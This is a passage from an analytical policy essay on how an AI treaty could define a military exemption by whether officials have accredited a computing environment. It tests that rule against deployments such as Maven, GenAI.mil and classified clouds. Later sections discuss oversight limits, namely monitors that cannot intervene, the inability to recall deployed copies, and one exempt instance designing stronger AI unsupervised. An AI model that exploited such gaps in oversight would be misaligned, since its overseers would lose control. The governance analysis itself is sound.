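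A separate resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, covers military AI from design to decommissioning and excludes the civilian domain. The two texts divide AI into military and non-military, but a general-purpose model that both a hospital and an army use doesn't clearly belong in either category. This causes little harm for the panel because its reports are "non-prescriptive", and the Dialogue lasts at most two days a year, so a chair can rule a topic out. Under a treaty with binding limits, each government would interpret "non-military" in its own favour. The Assembly may reconsider the terms at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

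### The nearest precedent

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for how US agencies use AI, including annual inventories and minimum safeguards for uses that seriously affect people. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) does not cover AI while it is "being used as a component of a National Security System", the US legal category for intelligence, military command, weapons and classified systems. A companion memorandum on purchasing also exempts AI that agencies acquire for such use, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*.

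OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) still excludes the same systems from the annual inventory, along with AI used within the Intelligence Community.

OMB's boundary is the closest of the four to the environment test, because it classifies running systems, not the models inside them. The same weights can be exempt in a targeting system and covered in a benefits office at the same time. OMB gives a similar example for a different exclusion. The memorandum doesn't apply when an agency examines an AI tool to find out whether the tool breaks the law, but it does apply when the agency uses that tool to investigate someone else.

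An exemption for national security systems depends on what a system does or the information it handles, whether or not anyone has approved it. A command system on an unapproved laptop would therefore be exempt. The environment test depends on approval, so the laptop would count as civilian until an official approved it. The environment test can also exempt systems that the other rule would not. An unclassified administrative tool running in an IL6 cloud passes the test, though it may not be a national security system.

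OMB's term "component" also produces different results from the environment test's "runs in". Suppose an unclassified command system sends text to a model in an ordinary commercial data centre and acts on the answer. The model is arguably a component of a national security system, and OMB's rules would then not cover it. The environment test would count the same instance as civilian because its chips are in an unaccredited data centre. OMB's wording suits the exemption's purpose better here, but an inspector would have to trace the connections between systems to apply it.

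OMB exempts national security systems from its rules but points agencies to other policies that still apply to them, including the Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons and the intelligence community's principles for AI ethics. A system exempt from an international agreement may not be subject to any rules that another government can enforce, so wording that works well in a domestic memorandum can exempt too much in a treaty.

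### A draft treaty without a military exemption

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has no exemption for military systems in its articles on training, chips and research. Its writers describe it as illustrative and say they are not experts in international law. A closely related version by Scher and colleagues, which has a different governing body, also has no such exemption in those articles.

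The limits are set in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The website's draft bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a state must report the run before it starts and hand over copies of the model if the treaty's agency asks for them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The ban would apply to a defence ministry that wanted to train a new frontier model, just as it would to a company.

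The executive council can permit exceptions by a two-thirds vote. The draft lists safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, plus other activities that the agency's head considers safe. Military use isn't on the list, although the council could presumably interpret the last item to include it if the major powers insisted.

Military data centres do get less intrusive inspection. Article VII lets the agency vary its methods according to a site's national-security sensitivity. In Scher and colleagues' version, sensitive sites might have more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during their visits. They expect that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, but they insist that somebody must still verify that the chips aren't doing prohibited work. They also concede that unequal inspection could damage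 the agreement if other parties thought it unfair.

This approach mostly avoids the need to define "military". If a site is wrongly labelled sensitive, inspectors see less of it, but the training limit still applies there, whereas under an exemption the same mistake would remove the limit. However, armed forces have to accept some checking of their data centres.

The smallest systems would go unmonitored because of their size, regardless of who owns them. Both drafts monitor only groups of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A small classified server near the fighting would usually fall below that threshold, as would a small university server. The classified server still couldn't be used in prohibited training.

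### Instance duties and model duties

The training ban is a model duty, as is the duty to report a training run and hand over copies of the model. A requirement to test new weights for dangerous abilities before deployment would be one too. Compliance depends on what the developer did to produce the weights, so it doesn't change when a customer installs them somewhere else.

Instance duties apply to a particular deployment of a model. An agreement might require operators to block requests for help with biological weapons, to report serious incidents within a few days, or to have a person approve each use of force that the system recommends. A deployment in one data centre can comply while another deployment of the same weights violates the agreement because its operator has removed the filter that blocks weapons requests.

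Some obligations could be written either as a model duty ("developers must test a model before its first release") or as an instance duty ("operators must test each system before switching it on"). Under the draft clause, that choice determines whether an armed force has to comply.

An exemption can release a state from one kind of duty but not the other. The AI Act may do this already. Article 2(3) excludes "AI systems" for military purposes and doesn't mention models, although the Act has separate duties for companies that sell general-purpose models. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the research exemption in Article 2(6) covers "AI systems or AI models", so the lawmakers evidently knew how to name both. On a literal reading, a company that sells one general-purpose model to hospitals and armies still owes its duties as a provider of that model,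 even though the army's system is exempt.

The draft clause follows the same pattern for two reasons. First, it sorts instances by where they run, and a model with copies in ten places has no single location to sort by. Second, the exemption is meant to protect what a government wants to hide or control, and most of that is in how it uses a system: the targets, the questions, and the rules of engagement. A general-purpose model that a company trained on ordinary text before any military use contains few of these secrets.

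The case against this split is strongest when the armed forces do the training. Weights fine-tuned on Secret reports may reproduce parts of them, so the weights are sensitive as well as the data. Scher and colleagues would give the treaty's staff access to the data behind monitored training runs, with logging and other safeguards for classified material. A defence ministry seems very unlikely to agree to that.

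The size thresholds reduce the conflict considerably. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, or short piece of text. Fine-tuning a trillion-weight model on a billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the draft treaty's reporting threshold. An armed force could do a lot of specialised fine-tuning without reporting it. It would have to report only training large enough to interest other states for reasons that have little to do with any secret reports in the training data.

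### Five criteria for a boundary

The 16-chip line shows how a drafter can defend a definition. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, a commentary on the same website, gives reasons for the number. Sixteen H100s at half their top speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Hobbyists seldom own that many. A lower line would cover more groups of chips, but groups of fewer than a hundred are already difficult to find. The commentary notes that the number may have to come down to eight. A boundary for military systems needs the same scrutiny, and five criteria cover most of the ways it can fail.

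The rule should be clear enough that two officials with the same facts would agree on the status of any instance at any moment, including during a move or after an approval lapses. The UN's "non-military domain" falls far short of this standard. Clarity alone is not worth much, however, because an arbitrary rule can also be clear.

The boundary should match the exemption's purpose, which is to protect military secrets and leave governments some control over how their forces use AI. Exempting systems that need no protection weakens the agreement, while applying the agreement to systems that no government would open to foreigners may keep the major military powers from signing.

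The boundary of a military exemption should resist manipulation. One way to compare rules is by what a government would have to spend or give up to move one more civilian instance across the boundary. Under a purpose rule, it may only have to add a sentence to a memorandum. Scher and colleagues tried to close similar gaps for chips. Their draft forbids states to split up a large group of chips, or to rotate small groups among sites, in order to avoid monitoring. Such clauses help, but they require inspectors to prove intent, so a boundary that a government would have to spend or give up a lot to cross is better.

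Outsiders should be able to check the boundary of a military exemption without learning secrets. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to receive only the information that verification requires, and the boundary determines how much that is. Inspectors may have to read the order a system is carrying out to check its purpose, but to check its location they may need only to know which machines are where and what accreditation they hold, although governments may keep some of that secret too. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices. If inspectors had to open a drone to check the boundary, it would probably go unchecked.

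Finally, every party should be able to apply the test. OMB's phrase only has to work for one government with one statute, but a treaty's parties classify information under different laws, and some have no commercial classified cloud. If the exemption covered only accredited clouds, a state that kept its military computers in a ministry building could not exempt them, while the United States could exempt whole cloud regions. The draft clause refers to machines and to national permission partly for this reason. More states can use this wording, but each would decide what its own permission requires.

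## Which uses fall on the wrong side of the line

The boundary of a military exemption should match the exemption's purpose, and armed forces now run enough AI models to check the environment test against real deployments. The check needs a definition of "military" that doesn't depend on accreditation. Roughly, a use is military if it helps armed forces prepare for, plan or carry out operations, or helps make their weapons.

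The test can miss a military use, so that an armed force has to follow the agreement's instance duties on a system it expected to keep to itself. It can also exempt a use that isn't military, so that those duties lapse for a system the drafters meant to cover. The table applies the draft clause to nine cases.

| Case | Use | Where the model runs | Status under the test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
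| 1 | Targeting with Maven | Classified networks | Military | Correct |
| 2 | Other military work with Maven | Unclassified networks | Civilian | Missed |
| 3 | GenAI.mil | IL5 cloud | Civilian | Disputed |
| 4 | Unclassified support for an operation | IL4 cloud | Civilian | Missed |
| 5 | Target recognition on a cheap drone | The drone itself | Civilian | Missed |
| 6 | Armed forces using commercial AI services | Commercial cloud | Civilian | Missed, unless the government has accredited the machines |
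| 7 | Nuclear weapons science | The US nuclear security agency's Secret cloud | Military | Disputed |
| 8 | Contractors' own classified work | Amazon's Secret Cloud for Industry, at IL6 | Military | Disputed |
| 9 | Civilian agencies' classified analysis | Secret and Top Secret clouds | Military | Wrongly exempted, though disputed for intelligence |

In the disputed cases the facts are fairly clear, and the answer depends on what a drafter thinks the exemption should protect.

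### Targeting in Maven

The test works best for Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 because its analysts could not keep up with its drone video. Some analysts spent sixteen-hour days watching the feeds, according to *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), testimony to Congress by the department's chief digital and AI officer.

The current software, the Maven Smart System, lets operators order strikes as well as search video. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes the process in its explainer *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Image-recognition models find possible targets in live drone or satellite video and mark them with yellow boxes. When an operator selects one, the software shows which aircraft or other weapons could strike it, with the time, distance and fuel involved. The operator can then order the strike and watch its effects in the same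 system. Language models let analysts ask questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and develop possible courses of action.

US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. The total reached 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. It included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September.

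Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that Maven's users consumed about 20 billion tokens in one day. A heavy civilian user with an expensive account might use 250,000 a day, so Maven's usage equaled that of about 80,000 such people.

This work is clearly military and takes place largely on classified networks. The government classifies a target list for much the same reason it would want to keep the list from treaty inspectors, so the accreditation is a good guide here.

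"Correct" here describes only the sorting. On the first day of the war, a strike killed well over 100 people at a school, reportedly because of outdated intelligence. Analysts at Fudan University caution that public evidence does not show that Maven or any particular AI model caused it. But if an agreement required operators to keep logs and report serious incidents, the United States would be exempt from doing either for the system its planners were using.

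CSIS writes that Maven operates on classified networks, but the department also uses it on unclassified ones. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that during the campaign classified use rose by 89% and unclassified use by 38%, month to month. Unclassified use must have become a smaller share of the total, though the growth rates don't show how small. The test sorts each instance separately, so Maven has no single status. A model on the unclassified network would count as civilian even if it were helping the same headquarters with the same war.

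### Military work on unclassified systems

GenAI.mil is by far the largest deployment that the test leaves on the civilian side. Its versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok are all cleared for IL5 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The platform had almost 1.7 million users by the start of July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

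James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defence, gave the same total in September and said that about half a million people seemed to use generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). In the same week, Graham (2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*) reported a figure that doesn't fit with Mazol's, so the officials were probably counting different things.

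Much of what these people do is office work that an insurance company would also do. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described loading his papers into an AI tool and having it draft an annual report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. Vincent mentions travel forms. But the department also lists planning and logistics among the uses of its ChatGPT, and Stanley says that some of the platform's agents give real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict. An officer who asks one of them what precautions a commander must take before an attack is doing military work.

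The published figures count users and agents but not what they use the systems for. If only one in twenty of the half a million regular users worked on operations, that would be 25,000 people, equivalent to a quarter of Maven's user base.

Whether the test is wrong to label GenAI.mil civilian depends on which reason for the exemption matters more. If the main reason is to protect secrets, the label is defensible, because the department has already decided that the information on the platform doesn't need to be classified. An incident report about the platform would seldom reveal a war plan, although a foreign government might learn something from many such reports together.

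If the exemption is meant to leave governments free to decide how their forces use AI, an accreditation level is harder to defend as the boundary. Suppose an agreement required operators to filter questions about explosives. The filter would apply on GenAI.mil, which is not accredited for Secret data, so an ordnance officer with a legitimate question would have to use a Secret terminal.

The department's plan to put frontier models on its classified networks would make such terminals more common. Mazol said the models would also go into special access programmes, which further restrict who may take part. An officer could then ask the same model the same question on two screens, and the agreement would treat one use as civilian and the other as military. Some of the operational work that the test now misses would count as military, but so would office work, since people on Secret networks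 also write reports and fill in forms.

The error is clearer at IL4, which DISA allows to be used for unclassified support of military operations. If a transport command runs a model in an IL4 cloud to reassign cargo flights when a runway closes, that instance counts as civilian under the test, even though troops depend on the result. Such support is important. Stanley lists logistics and personnel data among the things his office supplied for the Iran campaign, though he doesn't give their security level.

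The test may misclassify models on small drones, because these may not run in an accredited environment at all. Stanley's office has a programme called Swarm Forge for semi-autonomous drone swarms, and he cites the example of Ukraine, which makes millions of drones a year, many for less than $1,000 each. An army that expects to lose its drones to the enemy has good reason to keep classified information off them, and chips that hold no classified information don't need accreditation. The test would then count a model that identifies tanks from aboard an attack drone as civilian.

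The agreement's instance duties would therefore apply to the drone, including any duty to have a person approve each use of force. Many people who want rules for autonomous weapons would welcome this, but a defence ministry that had signed because its weapons were supposed to be exempt would not. The ministry could avoid these duties by approving the drone's chips for classified information, whether or not they needed to hold any.

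The draft clause works better for larger equipment outside the cloud. The Pentagon plans to send "data centers in a box" to forward units. They would run in trucks, trains and ships with no outside connection, and each could draw up to a megawatt, enough for several hundred H100s. The clause refers to machines, so such a box counts as military if officials have listed it and approved it for classified information.

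Armed forces also buy ordinary commercial services. The Israeli military bought OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's commercial cloud, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025). According to a later Fortune article on the investigation, the military's use of commercial AI products rose nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of October 2023, and it used Azure to transcribe, translate and process intelligence from mass surveillance. It could then compare the results with those of its own targeting systems. Dozens of army units bought Azure services, according to +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*.

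Unit 8200, an Israeli signals-intelligence unit, stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in a "customised and segregated area" of Azure, according to an account reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A model running there would be military, even though it was in a commercial company's cloud, if Israel had given written approval for those particular machines to handle classified information and had listed them. Otherwise it would be civilian. Even an outsider who knew exactly what the system did could not tell which it was.

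Individual officers' use is harder to trace. In October 2025 Major General William Taylor, the acting commander of US Eighth Army in South Korea, told DefenseScoop that "Chat and I are really close lately". "Chat" is slang for any AI chatbot, so the remark doesn't show where the model ran. A commander who planned an exercise with a personal subscription would be using a civilian instance, and nothing about the data centre would reveal the military use.

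The test does not depend on purpose, which has one advantage with commercial clouds. In a 2026 lawsuit over gas turbines at an xAI data centre, the US Justice Department argued that cutting off the power would threaten AI innovation that supports military operations. The Oman Observer's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* reports that the department relied on sworn testimony from Stanley that Maven used Grok. Common Dreams quotes Stanley as saying that the military "relies on derivatives" of xAI's commercial products.

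Under a rule based on purpose, the government could use the same argument to exempt the entire data centre, including its services to civilian customers. The argument fails under the environment test unless officials have accredited the machines.

### Classified work outside the armed forces

On 30 June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, announced a cloud for "Secret/Restricted Data". Restricted Data is a legal category covering the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material. AWS worked with the NNSA on the cloud.

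NNSA (2026) lists product development, simulation and data analysis among the cloud's uses. The agency expects the cloud to connect its laboratories, plants and other sites. The cloud will also host the agency's first projects under the Genesis Mission, which President Trump began by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI.

The announcement doesn't mention an Impact Level, so a treaty that exempted only "IL6" clouds might not exempt nuclear weapons design. The draft clause does exempt it, because officials have authorized the environment for classified information.

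There is a good case for calling this work military, because its main product is warheads for the armed forces and governments guard few secrets more closely. Foreign inspectors who learned too much about the models and their tasks might also help their own countries build a bomb, so even America's rivals have some interest in limiting what inspectors see.

On the other hand, NNSA is a civilian agency, and much of its laboratories' work is physics, materials science and engineering with uses beyond weapons. Many people would also want an AI agreement to stop models from helping anyone make weapons of mass destruction. It would be odd to exempt a nuclear weapons laboratory from that rule, although the nuclear powers are very unlikely to agree to apply it to their own laboratories.

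It seems reasonable to count weapons design as military and general science as civilian, but the accreditation test can't separate them when both run in the same cloud. NNSA doesn't say what its Genesis projects will be. Some may concern weapons, but a project on better batteries would also be exempt as soon as it moved into the cloud.

AWS launched its Secret Cloud for Industry on the same day, according to Intelligence Community News' *AWS launches Secret Cloud for Industry*. Defence contractors with security clearances can use it to run classified work that they own. Northrop Grumman, which makes the B-21 bomber, was the first to do so. Some research institutions, including university-affiliated research centres, can also use the service, according to Amazon.

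If Northrop Grumman's engineers use a model on a classified cloud to help design a bomber, the rough definition counts that as military because they are helping to make a weapon. But the reasons for an exemption apply only partly. The design is secret, but no commander loses any freedom of action if a company has to report that its coding assistant deleted a test database. The company could send the report to its own government, which could pass on news of the accident without mentioning the aircraft. A university centre doing early research that no armed force has yet decided to use has an even weaker claim to an exemption.

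This service also makes it cheaper to qualify for the exemption. Contractors used to build their own classified computer rooms, which the draft clause would also cover. Amazon says its customers can set up a new classified environment in days instead of months and pay only for what they use, and it is offering up to $20 million in credits to help them move.

The clearance rules would still keep a consumer product out. But engineers on a Secret programme can also use their assistant to write timesheets, and it remains a military instance while they do.

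Civilian agencies provide the clearest examples of wrongly exempted uses. Suppose a Treasury analyst uses a model in a Top Secret cloud to find out how a foreign bank evades sanctions, or a diplomat uses one in an IL6 cloud to compare a government's private statements about a trade deal. Neither is helping an armed force, but both uses are exempt.

Many more uses could soon fall on the wrong side of the line. AWS is offering the 18 agencies of the US intelligence community up to $1 billion in cloud credits through October 2030, according to Washington Technology. Half of those agencies belong to the Defense Department, and the others include the CIA and offices in the State and Treasury departments.

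Drafters could reasonably disagree about whether to treat intelligence as military. American law includes intelligence activities in its definition of a national security system, alongside weapons and military command. Maven would have little to display without intelligence, and the Pentagon wants to bring military and intelligence work closer together. Stanley describes projects that break down barriers between "Title 10" and "Title 50" data, which are roughly the military's and the intelligence agencies'. Removing those barriers makes it harder to tell which analyst's work will lead to a strike.

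But governments also spy in peacetime, on elections, trade talks and allies. If all of that counts as military, the exemption covers national security, not just the armed forces. The EU's lawmakers explicitly included national security in their exemption. A treaty's drafters could do the same, which would change the verdict on case 9 to "correct". If they want an exemption only for armed forces, they should include intelligence used in military operations and leave out the rest. Even this distinction would be hard to apply, because an analyst may not know which kind of intelligence a report contains until somebody uses it.

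### Moving the line

The draft clause starts the exemption at the lowest level of classified information. A drafter who disliked the results could lower the threshold to IL5 or raise it to Top Secret environments.

| Case | Line at IL5 | Line at classified information (the draft clause) | Line at Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Maven, classified | Correct | Correct | Missed for work at Secret |
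| 2. Maven, unclassified | Correct if it runs at IL5 | Missed | Missed |
| 3. GenAI.mil | Operational use correct; office work wrongly exempted | Operational use missed; office work correct | Operational use missed; office work correct |
| 4. Support at IL4 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| 5. Cheap drone | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| 6. Commercial services | Missed unless accredited | Missed unless accredited | Missed unless accredited for Top Secret |
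| 7. Nuclear security agency's cloud | Weapons design correct; general science wrongly exempted | Weapons design correct; general science wrongly exempted | Weapons design missed; general science correct |
| 8. Secret Cloud for Industry | Exempt, disputed | Exempt, disputed | Civilian, disputed |
| 9. Civilian agencies' analysis | Wrongly exempted | Wrongly exempted | Correct at Secret; wrongly exempted at Top Secret |

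A line at IL5 would exempt GenAI.mil and probably the unclassified part of Maven, since DISA requires unclassified national security systems to be at IL5 or higher. The exemption would cover GenAI.mil even when people use it to write travel forms and congressional reports. DISA's examples of IL5 customers also include the military's medical network, educational organisations and the commissaries, which are grocery shops for service members and their families. A model that a commissary uses to decide how much food to order could therefore count as a military system.

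The clause would also need new wording. Most governments recognise "classified information", but IL5 depends on American categories of sensitive unclassified information for which other parties may have no equivalent. Lowering the threshold again, to IL4, would bring in the cargo flights, but the exemption might then also cover clouds that serve state and local governments. The cheap drone and the officer's personal subscription would still fall outside it.

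Drawing the line at Top Secret would make the exemption much smaller. NNSA's cloud, Secret Cloud for Industry, the diplomat's work on the trade deal, and any part of Maven that runs at Secret would all count as civilian. The published figures don't divide Maven's classified use by level, but armed forces have a practical reason to keep a lot of battlefield information at Secret, because more of their own people and allies can then read it.

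Intelligence agencies do much of their most sensitive work at Top Secret. The higher line would therefore still exempt the Treasury analyst but treat some of the targeting in Iran as civilian, which is nearly the opposite of what a military exemption is for.

No other level would remove both kinds of error. A line at a given accreditation level exempts every use that runs in an environment at that level or higher, with unaccredited environments counted as level 0. To avoid mistakes, the line must be higher than the level of every non-military use and no higher than the level of any military use. That is impossible if even one military use runs at a lower level than one non-military use.

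Any line *t* above 0 and no higher than Top Secret fails to exempt the drone, which is military but has *L* = 0, and exempts the Treasury analyst's work, which runs at Top Secret but isn't military. Raising *t* can only remove uses from the exemption and lowering it can only add them, so moving it either way reduces one kind of error at the risk of increasing the other.

The levels rank information by how much harm its loss would cause. A cheap drone may carry no information worth hiding from soldiers who recover its wreckage, while an analyst's file on a foreign bank may contain an informant's name.

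## When the same weights run on both sides

A commercial model reaches a classified cloud as a copy. The developer gives a file containing the weights to the company that runs the cloud. Somebody checks the file and carries it across the air gap, engineers load it onto chips inside, and an official accepts the risk of running it there. Cleared users then send questions to the copy through the cloud company's software, while the original keeps serving everyone else.

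Amazon did this with Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in January 2025, when it opened Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, in its Top Secret cloud. Anthropic had released the model to the public in October 2024, so cleared users waited about three months. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the service had an authority to operate but still lacked the commercial product's tools for connecting a model to a customer's documents and for building agents, which AWS planned to add later. AWS also says it doesn't keep customers' questions, use them to improve the model or share them with the developer.

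Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network before bringing in a model (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). By August 2025, Venado was running OpenAI's o3 for researchers across the nuclear weapons laboratories. OpenAI had released o3 to the public that April.

New versions have to enter the same way. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, told a court that the company could update a deployed Claude only if the government and the cloud provider approved, and that it couldn't see what military users typed, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). Anthropic had an interest in saying so, since the Pentagon was treating it as a possible saboteur. But the government later stopped contesting this, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's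 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which went mostly in Anthropic's favour, treats it as undisputed that the company has no back-door access to a deployed model.

The copy of a model inside a classified cloud can be several versions behind the one outside. A developer may even retire a model from public sale while a classified customer keeps using it, so that weights that once ran on both sides of the boundary run only on the classified side.

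### The shared-weights argument

A critic of the environment test can build an objection out of this copying:

1. The agreement regulates what a model can do.
2. A model's weights fix what it can do.
3. The same weights run on both sides of the boundary.
4. Therefore, the location of a copy changes nothing that the agreement regulates.

If the conclusion is true, there is no good reason for the test to exempt one copy of the weights and not the other. The argument is valid, so a defender of the test has to reject at least one premise.

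A model's weights mostly fix what it can do, but what people can do with it also depends on the filters, tools, documents and instructions around it. The research organisation RAND describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities, and a model that never learned Korean will not learn it by being moved to a classified cloud. When AWS launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its Top Secret cloud without the agent tool, customers there could do less with it than commercial customers could, even with identical weights. The advantage could later reverse. An analyst whose copy can search satellite images might find a missile battery that no civilian user of the same model could find.

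An instance consists of weights and a set-up, and what it can do depends on both. The weights determine the most that anyone could get out of the model with the best possible set-up, and most set-ups fall short of that. A drafter therefore needs to consider the set-up unless they care only about that maximum and not about how people are currently using the system.

It is harder to establish whether the weights are the same. They seem to have been the same for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which AWS offered under its commercial name. Since March 2025, though, the Defense Department has used Claude Gov, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes as dedicated models for national security users. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company was the first to supply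 such customers with custom models.

TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* calls the versions on GenAI.mil custom variants, but "custom", like "military-tuned", does not specify whether the weights are new. According to the department's announcement, as quoted by Vincent, the main features of ChatGPT Mil are chat, files, projects and custom GPTs (chatbots with saved instructions). OpenAI could supply all of these with the commercial weights.

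The critic can fairly reply that slight differences in weights hardly help the environment test. If two models share nearly all their training, their ceilings are probably close, and a boundary between them still looks arbitrary. So the premise that the same weights run on both sides is approximately true for many deployments, and how closely it holds depends on what the developer or the customer changed.

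The argument's weakest premise is that the agreement regulates what a model can do. That is roughly true of model duties, but instance duties concern what people do with a running system.

A model duty is a condition on *w* and how a developer made it, while an instance duty is a condition on the pair (*w*, *s*). An instance (*w*, *s*₁) in a commercial data centre and an instance (*w*, *s*₂) in a Secret cloud share *w*, so they either both satisfy a model duty or both violate it. But *s*₁ and *s*₂ can differ, so one instance can satisfy an instance duty while the other violates it. The shared-weights argument is therefore sound for model duties but not for instance duties.

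### A training limit applies to every copy

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and a company trains a model with three times that much. The company violates the agreement during training. Copying the weights to a Top Secret region afterward doesn't undo the violation, and wouldn't create one if the run had stayed below the limit.

Exempting classified copies from the limit would give the armed force nothing if the developer also sold the model to the public, because the civilian copies would still bring the model under the limit. If the developer never released the model publicly, every copy would be exempt and the limit would not apply at all. Such a rule would reward companies for building their largest models solely for classified customers. The draft clause avoids this by keeping model duties in force everywhere.

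Evaluation duties work the same way until a model fails the evaluation. If testers found that a new model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the agreement might forbid anyone to run it until the developer fixed it. The test result would apply to every copy. But a ban on running the model is an instance duty, so under the draft clause a government could keep using the copy in its Secret cloud.

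The drafter could instead require the developer to stop supplying the weights, which would prevent new copies from going in but wouldn't remove the copies already inside. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told an appeals court it has no "kill switch" for deployed models, and a company can't recall a file from a network it can't reach. An order to delete a dangerous model would therefore have to bind the government that holds the copy, and the clause would have to say that a classified environment is no defence.

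### Filters, users and logs differ between copies

The Anthropic case shows that two deployments by one developer can differ widely in their safeguards and usage policies. Commercial Claude has safeguards that monitor for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that gives each prompt a risk score but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. By January 2026, the usage policy for the Defense Department permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California calls this policy a purely contractual limit because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it.

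OpenAI's agreement with the department, announced on 28 February 2026, puts more of the limits into the deployment. OpenAI says that the department may use its models only through the cloud and that it will not put them on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field such as a drone. OpenAI runs and controls the filters and can update the classifiers, smaller programs that look for prohibited uses. Cleared OpenAI engineers and safety researchers also work with the government. An addition on 2 March excluded intelligence agencies such as the NSA, which would need a new agreement.

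All of these terms govern deployment by determining which machines run the model, what checks its answers, who maintains it and who may use it. OpenAI could send the same weights to another customer on completely different terms. A treaty could likewise require certain filters or logs on some instances but not on others.

This account comes from OpenAI, which was defending the deal from public criticism, and it doesn't show how well the filters work. The contract also permits "all lawful purposes". Its restriction on autonomous weapons applies where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so the restriction wouldn't cover a weapon if none of these required it. OpenAI says the contract applies the relevant laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, which would at least stop the department from loosening the restriction by rewriting its own rules.

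Still, the terms suggest that a model can carry obligations even in a classified cloud. Anthropic had little control over its deployed models, while OpenAI describes having a good deal of control over its own. If a treaty exempts classified instances from a duty to filter or log, it does so because governments asked for the exemption. Negotiators could keep one or two duties in force inside classified clouds without inventing a new kind of deployment.

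### Cloud models and targeting

OpenAI argues that its cloud-only rule keeps its models out of fully autonomous weapons, because these would have to carry the model on board. An obvious objection is that a model can help choose who is killed without being on the weapon. It can sort intelligence in a data centre and send a list of targets to an officer, who passes it to a pilot.

Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, makes a similar point in Scientific American about Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems that reportedly produced very long target lists for human approval. He says such systems essentially automate "the targeting element", even though they fall outside the strict definition of an autonomous weapon. The article raises the question of whether Claude could have been doing something similar inside Palantir's systems without anyone at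 Anthropic being able to say where analysis ended and targeting began.

The same question now applies to Claude's replacements. Emil Michael told Vincent and other reporters in September that Maven's users found Grok much faster than either ChatGPT or Claude. Speed matters in this work. The pace on the first day of the Iran campaign was roughly a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Many officers work in parallel, so the figure doesn't show how long each one spent on a decision, but it suggests why commanders would want a model to do much of the preparation.

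The objection is sound if the cloud-only rule is meant to safeguard human control. A drone with a working radio link could even take instructions from a cloud model, though jamming would make that unreliable. But the objection doesn't support the shared-weights argument. The same weights might rank targets for a headquarters and mark a student's essay, and the first use is alarming because of what happens to the answer. A rule for this problem would apply where an answer becomes an order, for instance by requiring an officer to record the evidence for each target before approving it. That is an instance duty, and the draft clause would exempt Maven's classified instances from it.

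### Harms that need only one copy

A narrower version of the shared-weights argument is harder to answer. In this version, two copies can have different duties, but a single exempt copy is enough to create some dangers.

The risk of exempting a classified cloud depends on the rule. One rule might require operators to block requests for help with making a virus. The risk grows with the number of people who can ask, and a classified cloud admits only cleared users, so exempting its copies of the model adds a fairly small risk, though an insider could still misuse one. Another rule might forbid operators to let AI systems design more powerful AI systems without supervision. Even if ten thousand civilian instances comply, a single exempt instance may produce a more powerful system, which its developer can then copy. How fast it could do so depends on how many chips the classified cloud holds.

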